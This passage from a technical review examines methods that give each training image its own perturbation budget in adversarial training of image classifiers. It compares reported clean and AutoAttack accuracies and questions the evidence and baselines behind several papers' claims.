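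The gains under attack are fewer than 50 of the 10,000 test images, and one-step training is unusually fragile, so the result may not hold for ten-step PGD. But it is evidence against giving uncertain images larger budgets, at least in this kind of training.

Their method, distribution-aware dynamic guidance (DDG), follows from these tests. It ranks the images in a batch and sets

$$\xi_i = \tfrac{8}{255} + \tfrac{2}{255}\big[\tanh(r_i-8)-\tanh(120-r_i)\big]$$

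where ξ is the budget and r is the rank. The function tanh switches quickly from −1 to 1 around zero, so about eight images at one end of the ranking get 4/255, about eight at the other end get 12/255, and the rest keep 8/255. Zhao and colleagues intend the larger budget for the confident end, which requires counting ranks up from the least confident image, although their text describes the opposite order. DDG also adjusts the labels of misclassified images.

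**Budgets that grow near the boundary.** Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling*, compute the budget afresh for each image and training step. DES, as they call it, uses

$$\varepsilon_x = \varepsilon_{\min} + \lambda\,\sigma(x),\qquad \sigma(x)=\alpha\,\tilde g(x)+\beta\,\tilde H(x)+\gamma\,\tilde u(x),\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$$

- g is the ℓ2 length of the loss's gradient with respect to the image.
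- H is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes.
- u is the variance of the probabilities over three passes with randomly chosen neurons switched off.

The tilde means DES rescales each signal so that the lowest value in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. All three signals are high for images the network finds difficult. With a minimum budget of 4/255, a λ of 8/255 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an ambiguous image with signals of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gets a budget of 10.5/255. A clear image with signals of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1 gets 4.7/255. IAAT would tend to give the clear image the larger budget.

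ADES keeps the signals but replaces the fixed weights with a small neural network that trains alongside the classifier. In *Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling for Instance-Aware Adversarial Training*, Mitkiy, Johnson and colleagues (2025) state that ADES gives easy examples smaller budgets and hard or ambiguous ones larger budgets.

But their training objective adjusts the small network to lower the worst-case loss, which can never rise when a ball shrinks. Minimising that loss therefore pushes every budget towards the minimum, most strongly for images whose loss climbs fastest as the ball grows, which are mostly the difficult ones. Unless the code contains something the formula omits, a small network trained this way would not learn the stated rule. Both papers also list the wrong authors for IAAT and MMA, which is another reason to check their claims closely.

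### When each direction could be right

The disagreement is partly about what "near the boundary" means. An image can be near the boundary because it is ambiguous or because the network classifies it poorly.

The overlap argument applies to ambiguous images, so the smaller budget is right for them. A larger one trains the network to ignore differences that people use to tell the classes apart. Mislabelled images are similar, because training on strong attacks against them reinforces the wrong label.

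The case for a larger budget is stronger when the photograph is clear but the network handles it badly. An attacker who can use 8/255 will use it on that photograph too, and a network that trained on it at 2/255 has had little training against attacks that strong. A small budget can also persist, because it leaves the decision boundary close to the example, so the next attack succeeds and the budget is not raised. Mitkiy and colleagues warn for this reason that a uniform budget under-trains the difficult examples.

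A larger budget may not repair the weakness. Ding and colleagues' analysis suggests that an attack far beyond an image's margin may not widen that margin, so a budget that starts small and rises as the boundary moves away would work better. IAAT, MMA and CAT all allow this, so they give difficult images smaller budgets at any one moment but can still make them robust over the whole run. This doesn't always happen, since MMA left a fifth of images almost on the boundary.

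DES could work where the network has room to improve and the difficult images are clear to people. But none of its three signals separates those images from ambiguous or mislabelled ones, and it has no rule for images the network already gets wrong, whereas IAAT and MMA train on those images unaltered. Fakorede and colleagues report that methods with the same aim as DES, which keep one budget but give vulnerable images more weight in the loss, hold up poorly against strong attacks. This is only indirect evidence against DES, because DES changes an image's budget rather than its weight.

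### What the DES bound covers

Mitkiy and colleagues support DES with a proposition. If R is the average worst-case loss, then for a given set of weights θ

$$\big|R^{(\varepsilon)}(\theta)-R^{(\varepsilon_x)}(\theta)\big| \;\le\; L\cdot\mathbb E_x\big[\,|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_x|\,\big]$$

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the image. The reason is simple. Every point in the larger of two balls lies within |ε − εₓ| of a point in the smaller one, and the loss can change by at most L times that distance.

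The bound limits only the change in average loss, so it doesn't certify that any individual prediction is stable. The loss on some images can change a lot even when the average barely changes. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If budgets differ from 8/255 by 2/255 on average and L is 100, the bound is 0.78, which is more than the loss of a network that guesses between two classes.

It does not favour the DES rule either, because swapping the budgets so that clear images get the larger ones leaves the right-hand side unchanged, provided the average difference stays the same. It also compares two losses at the same weights, whereas training with different budgets leads to different weights. Mitkiy and colleagues conclude that varying the budget "does not violate robustness guarantees", but PGD training does not provide any.

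### Per-example radii in certified training

Certified training can set each image's budget with a proof instead of an attack. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) introduce ACERT in *Adaptive Certified Training*. For each image, ACERT finds the largest radius at which IBP can still prove the correct class, then trains the image at that radius. The radius is zero for a misclassified image and has an upper limit.

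The small network used earlier to explain IBP shows how this works:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$$

For inputs within a radius r ≤ 1 of x = 0, IBP's lower bound on y is 1.5 − (1 + a)r. When a = 1, this bound reaches zero at r = 0.75, which is the certified radius. Lowering a to 0.8 raises the radius to 0.83. Real networks have no such formula, so ACERT finds the radius with a standard root-finding routine, which usually needs two to four rounds of IBP.

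Let B be IBP's upper bound on the best wrong score minus the correct score, so that the proof works while B is negative. At the certified radius r*, where B is zero, the radius responds to the weights as

$$\frac{\partial r^*}{\partial \theta} = -\,\frac{\partial B/\partial\theta}{\partial B/\partial r}$$

The denominator is positive because a larger ball widens the intervals, so a step that lowers B at the certified radius increases the radius, much as MMA's step increases the distance to the boundary. In practice, ACERT lowers the cross-entropy at the certified radius instead of B, since cross-entropy is easier to optimise.

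Training at the certified radius also limits over-regularisation. In the example with a = 1, IBP training at a radius of 1 gives a worst-case margin of −0.5 and a loss of 0.97, while ACERT trains at 0.75, where the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. In a deep network the fixed-radius loss can be far larger. ACERT's loss on a correctly classified image never exceeds the logarithm of the number of classes (2.3 for CIFAR-10), so images that IBP can't yet certify at the full radius no longer dominate training.

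ACERT still needs a ramp, so Nurlanov and colleagues gradually raise the upper limit on the radius. Otherwise, images with large certified radii early in training would restrict the network too much. Removing the ramp worsened ACERT's results, but less than it worsened those of fixed-radius IBP training.

ACERT's radii affect only the training loss, so unlike per-image noise in randomised smoothing they need no proof of their own.

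Nurlanov and colleagues evaluate networks by clean accuracy and average certified radius. At equal clean accuracy, ACERT reached up to twice the average radius of fixed-radius IBP training. Gains at small budgets raise this average, as they do expected robustness, so a network can improve it without certifying more images at 8/255. Nurlanov and colleagues also certified every network with IBP alone, which puts SABR at a disadvantage because its networks need a stronger verifier to prove much of their robustness.

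## Whether per-example budgets beat a well-chosen fixed one

Most papers on per-example budgets report higher clean accuracy than training at a fixed 8/255, but lowering the budget for every image also raises clean accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with N-FGSM, a one-step method that relies on added noise, at four fixed budgets. Clean accuracy was 87.40% at 4/255, 79.05% at 8/255, 69.36% at 12/255 and 61.20% at 16/255. Lowering the budget by 1/255 therefore raises clean accuracy by about two points, with some loss of robustness at 8/255. A per-example method that gains four points of clean accuracy and loses one or two under attack may be no better than a fixed budget of 6/255.

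A fair test trains a series of networks at different fixed budgets, plots their clean accuracy against their accuracy under attack, and checks whether the per-example method lands above that curve. Suppose training at 8/255 gives 80% clean accuracy and 50% under attack, and training at 6/255 gives 84% and 48%. A per-example method that reaches 84% and 48% does no better than the second network, but one that reaches 84% and 50% is an improvement. The fixed-budget networks need the same architecture and an equally good training recipe. The test also has to cover several attack sizes, because a method can raise accuracy at 4/255 while lowering it at 12/255.

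The test should use AutoAttack, because PGD overestimates the robustness of some methods much more than others. GAIRAT keeps the budget fixed but gives images near the decision boundary more weight in the loss. When Fakorede and colleagues compared six earlier methods on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT had the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD, 60.76%, and the lowest under AutoAttack, 42.29%. None of the per-example papers discussed below ran the whole test.

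### IAAT and its own fixed-budget curve

Balaji and colleagues came closest to testing this with IAAT, their 2019 method that raises or lowers each image's budget depending on whether PGD succeeds. They trained networks with fixed budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, in steps of 1/255, and plotted IAAT against them. IAAT lay above the fixed-budget curve, with or without its warm-up epochs.

The table gives CIFAR results at 8/255 under PGD with 1,000 steps.

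| Data and network | Fixed 8/255: clean | Fixed 8/255: PGD | IAAT: clean | IAAT: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 42.36% | 87.26% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85% | 44.84% | 91.34% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 19.91% | 63.90% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58% | 25.49% | 68.80% | 24.36% |

The wide CIFAR-10 network is the only one on which IAAT improved both clean accuracy and robustness. Its clean accuracy is uncertain, because two other tables in the same paper give 90.67% for what appears to be the same network. On the other three networks, IAAT gained a lot of clean accuracy but lost a little robustness, so the claim of improvement depends on the plotted curve.

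The fixed-budget networks on that curve were weak by later standards. Balaji and colleagues' ResNet-18 kept 43.79% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Fakorede and colleagues' fixed-budget ResNet-18 kept 52.72% under 20-step PGD, with slightly higher clean accuracy (84.10%). Robust overfitting may explain much of the difference, since Balaji and colleagues trained their network for 200 epochs. A better training recipe would raise the whole fixed-budget curve, perhaps past IAAT's point, although it might improve IAAT too.

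The other problem is that the evidence under attack comes from PGD, as AutoAttack did not exist yet. On the wide CIFAR-10 network without warm-up, going from 10 to 1,000 PGD steps cut IAAT's accuracy by 4.0 points, compared with 2.0 for the fixed-budget network. The 10-step attack therefore missed more adversarial examples on IAAT, and an attack stronger than 1,000-step PGD might find more still. The version with warm-up lost only 2.0 points, but against attacks computed on a separately trained copy its accuracy was 58.20%, compared with 62.77% for the fixed-budget network. Attacks with full access to the network do more damage than these, so the result doesn't prove that PGD overestimated its robustness, but it is surprising given the gain under direct attack.

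On ImageNet there is no curve at all, only one fixed-budget network trained at 16/255. The table shows ResNet-50.

| Test budget | Fixed 16/255 | IAAT |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50.99% | 62.71% |
| 4/255 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| 8/255 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
| 12/255 | 44.71% | 39.90% |
| 16/255 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

IAAT gains at small budgets and loses heavily at large ones, with the crossover somewhere between 8/255 and 12/255. The deeper ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 show the same crossover. Training at a smaller fixed budget should also produce this pattern, so these results can't show that per-example budgets helped. The obvious comparison would have been a network trained at a fixed 8/255 or 10/255.

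The ImageNet figures also come from a weak attack, which picks a wrong class at random for each image and succeeds only if the network outputs that class. With a thousand classes, the chosen one usually looks nothing like the image, which is why the fixed-budget network lost only 0.1 points at 4/255. These accuracies are not comparable with AutoAttack scores.

IAAT did improve accuracy on images altered by common corruptions rather than attacks. Across 19 such corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-18's average accuracy rose from 73.73% to 78.82%, compared with 72.71% for ordinary training. Balaji and colleagues did not report results on these images for networks trained at smaller fixed budgets.

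### MMA under independent testing

MMA trains each image at its estimated distance from the decision boundary. The late-2020 version of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* reports independent results for an MMA network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 84.36% clean accuracy and 41.44% under AutoAttack. The 2018 network that established PGD training is better on both measures, but the comparison is unfair to MMA because the 2018 network is much larger, a WideResNet-34-10 against MMA's WideResNet-28-4.

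Fakorede and colleagues removed that objection by training MMA on the larger architecture. MMA's clean accuracy was 86.29%, about the same as the 86.21% of their fixed-budget network, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 44.52%, against 51.92%. MMA scored slightly higher under 20-step PGD, with 57.12% against 56.12%, so a test with PGD alone would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

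MMA does little better with ℓ2 budgets. It ranks last among the eight defences RobustBench lists at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with 88.02% clean accuracy and 66.09% under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 trained with a fixed budget reaches 88.67% and 67.68%.

### The scores for DES and ADES

DES gives larger budgets to images near the boundary. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Mitkiy and colleagues report 85.0% clean accuracy and 53.1% under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, ahead of every method they compare it with. That lead depends on how well the other methods were trained. *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness* (Li and Spratling, 2025) collects several scores that other groups measured for the same methods. TRADES, in the table below, is a fixed-budget method that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any change the attack makes to the prediction. Each cell gives clean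 accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Mitkiy and colleagues | Fakorede and colleagues | Li and Spratling | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.2% / 44.8% | 86.21% / 51.92% | 85.90% / 53.42% | 87.14% / 44.04% |
| TRADES | 82.3% / 49.7% | 84.70% / 53.06% | 85.72% / 53.40% | 84.92% / 53.08% |
| MMA | 84.1% / 50.5% | 86.29% / 44.52% | not listed | 84.36% / 41.44% (smaller network) |

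The DES paper's MMA figure is 6 points higher than Fakorede and colleagues' result on the same architecture and 9 points higher than RobustBench's. Luck or better tuning can't easily explain this gap, because the paper's other two baselines are too low. Its TRADES figure is more than three points below what three other sources report, and its PGD training figure is far below the two recent measurements, though close to the 2018 network's.

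DES has no lead over the better baselines. Its 53.1% equals the leaderboard's figure for TRADES, a method from 2019, and Li and Spratling's ordinary PGD training slightly beats it on both clean accuracy and robustness. This comparison mixes training recipes from different groups. DES might still improve a stronger recipe, but the DES paper doesn't show that it would.

Another reason for caution is that, for all five methods, the paper reports accuracy only 1.7 to 2.4 points higher under 20-step PGD than under AutoAttack. In Fakorede and colleagues' test, the gap was 4.2 points for PGD training and 12.6 for MMA.

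The follow-up paper on ADES, a method that replaces DES's fixed weights with a small network, adds to the doubt. Mitkiy and colleagues report 85.0% clean accuracy and 53.3% under AutoAttack for ADES, and 84.5% and 50.8% for a version with fixed weights, which is the DES rule. The DES paper reported 53.1% under AutoAttack for that rule with the same architecture and 100-epoch schedule, so the gain from learning the weights is either 2.5 points or 0.2. The fixed weights may have differed between the two runs. The results for the other four methods match to the last digit in all 24 figures, which suggests that Mitkiy and colleagues copied them from the DES paper.

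The training time reported in the ADES paper is also implausibly short for a network of this size. The paper uses 20-step PGD in training, which takes about 21 forward and backward passes through the network for each of the 50,000 images. It reports 105 seconds per epoch for standard adversarial training on one V100 graphics card, which would require about 10,000 forward and backward passes a second.

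The wrong references in both papers, noted earlier, concern IAAT and MMA, the two most important baselines for DES. When Mitkiy and colleagues revised the DES paper in November 2025, they kept the abstract's claim that DES consistently improves on fixed budgets and earlier adaptive methods. Until another group trains and tests DES, the reported scores are weak evidence for giving ambiguous images larger budgets.

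### DDG and the difference between PGD and AutoAttack

Zhao and colleagues built DDG, a one-step method that gives confident images larger budgets, on TDAT, which softens the labels but uses the same budget for every image. The table compares the two on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
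| TDAT | 82.46% | 55.41% | 49.99% | 48.06% |
| DDG | 82.67% | 59.33% | 49.86% | 48.08% |

A lead of almost four points under PGD shrinks to two images out of 10,000 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, DDG is 0.07 points behind TDAT under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint. At the end of CIFAR-10 training, DDG leads TDAT by 0.8 points, so it seems to lose less robustness in the last epochs.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the attacks give different results because PGD pushes an image away from its correct class in any direction, while C&W pushes it toward the wrong class that is easiest to reach. On this account, sharper class boundaries make it harder to push an image out of its class in general but can leave a clear path to one particular class. They also point out that two other one-step methods, FGSM-PGI and FGSM-PGK, score slightly higher than DDG under AutoAttack but much lower under other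 attacks. This is a poor argument for DDG, since an attacker will use whichever attack works best.

DDG also adjusts labels and adds a smoothing term, so its total score is weak evidence about the budgets. One ablation isolates their effect by removing only the budget rule. At the best checkpoint, the rule added 0.97 points of clean accuracy, 0.90 under ten-step PGD and 0.28 under C&W. This is a fairly clean test because DDG's budgets average about 8/255, so the gain can't come from moving every image to a smaller or larger budget. The effect is small, though, and the ablation doesn't report AutoAttack results.

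### Vulnerability-aware budgets and a missing control

Fakorede and colleagues' formula, which gives confidently classified images larger budgets, has the best results of the pure budget methods. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, it raised clean accuracy from 86.21% to 86.82% and AutoAttack accuracy from 51.92% to 54.16%. Robustness rose by about two points on a ResNet-18 and on TinyImageNet, and by almost four on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The wide network was also more accurate under PGD at 6/255, 10/255 and 12/255.

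The comparison is confounded because the method trains at 4/255 for 80 epochs before the formula sets the budgets, while the fixed-budget baseline follows the standard 8/255 setting. The paper's experiments can partly separate the effect of the 4/255 phase from the effect of varying budgets between images. The setting α controls how much the budgets vary, and at α = 0.1 they lie between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255, so all images get nearly the same budget.

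| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 8/255 | 86.21% | 51.92% |
| 4/255 first, then α = 0.1 | 88.93% | 51.67% |
| 4/255 first, then α = 0.58 | 86.82% | 54.16% |
| 4/255 first, then α = 1.2 | 83.75% | 53.50% |
| α = 0.58 throughout | 84.39% | 53.87% |

The early epochs at 4/255 account for the gain in clean accuracy, since following them with an almost uniform budget gives 2.7 points more clean accuracy than fixed training at nearly the same robustness. This supports changing the budget over time. Varying it strongly between images as well adds 2.5 points of robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points.

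But this result could itself reflect a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Most training images are classified correctly, so the formula raises the average budget as well as varying it between images. Fakorede and colleagues did not run the control that would separate these effects, which is 80 epochs at 4/255 followed by 30 epochs at a uniform 10/255 or 11/255. The control might do worse, since Wang and Liu found that raising the late budget for every image lowered clean accuracy a lot and hardly improved accuracy under AutoAttack, but they used a different network and recipe.

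The gain also depends on the baseline, and falls from 2.2 points to 0.7 against Li and Spratling's PGD training, which had 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack. Fakorede and colleagues also chose α partly by its AutoAttack score, which tends to inflate the chosen setting's result.

### Singling out vulnerable images without changing their budget

Li and Spratling think that larger budgets for hard-to-attack images are a mistake. They measure an image's vulnerability as the loss under attack minus the loss on the unaltered image. When they trained on CIFAR-10 with a fixed budget of 8/255, vulnerability became increasingly uneven across images. Attacks within the budget fooled the most robust network of the run on about 20% of the training images, and a third of the budget was enough for about 5%. Around half withstood twice the budget. For about 14%, no perturbation in the attack's direction changed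 the prediction, even at some 30 times the budget, when a person could no longer tell what the image showed. A network that keeps its prediction at that point has become too insensitive to changes in the image, and an even larger budget would make it more so.

Their explanation starts from a straight-line approximation of the loss around each image. Adversarial training then minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[L(x_i) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x_i)\|_1\Big]$$

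Training minimises only the total across images, so it can let the gradient grow on one image if that shrinks the gradients on others by more. If one image's term rises from 1 to 3 while three others fall from 1 to 0.1, the total drops by 0.7, but the first image becomes much easier to attack. Li and Spratling call this a robust shortcut.

To test whether it does harm, they fine-tuned a robust network with a penalty on how much an attack changes the class scores of the 10% most vulnerable images in each batch. The share of images whose loss rises by at least 1 under attack fell from 12.38% to 0.14%, and accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 51.78% to 55.95%. The result supports their account, though the penalty also adds regularisation, which can help for other reasons.

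The full method, ISEAT, keeps every image at 8/255 and varies the strength of the penalty by ranking each batch by vulnerability. The most vulnerable image gets a weight of 1, the middle one about 0.5 and the least vulnerable close to 0. ISEAT also uses adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss before computing each update. Many strong fixed-budget methods use AWP too, so a useful comparison has to separate methods that use it from those that don't. All the networks here are WideResNet-34-10s tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

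| Method | Treatment of individual images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | All the same | 85.90% | 53.42% |
| Vulnerability-aware | Larger budgets for confident images | 86.82% | 54.16% |
| PGD training with AWP | All the same | 85.57% | 54.04% |
| AWP, best entry without extra data on RobustBench | All the same | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| Vulnerability-aware with AWP | Larger budgets for confident images | 87.61% | 56.02% |
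| LAS with AWP | A second network sets each attack | 87.74% | 55.52% |
| ISEAT | Stronger penalty for vulnerable images | 86.02% | 56.54% |

LAS trains its second network to make the attacks as damaging as possible, the reverse of the objective in the ADES paper. The leaderboard's AWP entry is probably the version built on TRADES, which would explain its lead over PGD training with AWP.

Most of ISEAT's 3.1-point lead over PGD training may come from smoothing rather than from treating images differently, so it may be only weak support for Li and Spratling's view. They report that smoothing both the inputs and the weights adds 3.04 points. If they measured that without ranking the images, the ranking adds almost nothing. GAIRAT also favours vulnerable images and has one of the worst AutoAttack scores, so the choice of which images to favour doesn't determine robustness on its own.

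They also call the opposite strategy "fundamentally defective", citing friendly adversarial training, which weakens the attack on easily fooled images and has only 47.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. But that network has 87.97% clean accuracy, and RobustBench lists another from the same paper, with the same architecture, that has 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% under AutoAttack. The low score partly reflects its makers' choice to favour clean accuracy over robustness.

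The vulnerability-aware and LAS rows are the strongest evidence for per-example attacks. With AWP, both have about two points more clean accuracy than the leaderboard's fixed-budget entry, and their AutoAttack scores are within 0.7 points of that entry's. But judging by the slope in Teymourian and colleagues' results, a fixed budget of 7/255 would also add about two points of clean accuracy, and none of these papers trained AWP at 7/255 to measure how much robustness it would lose.
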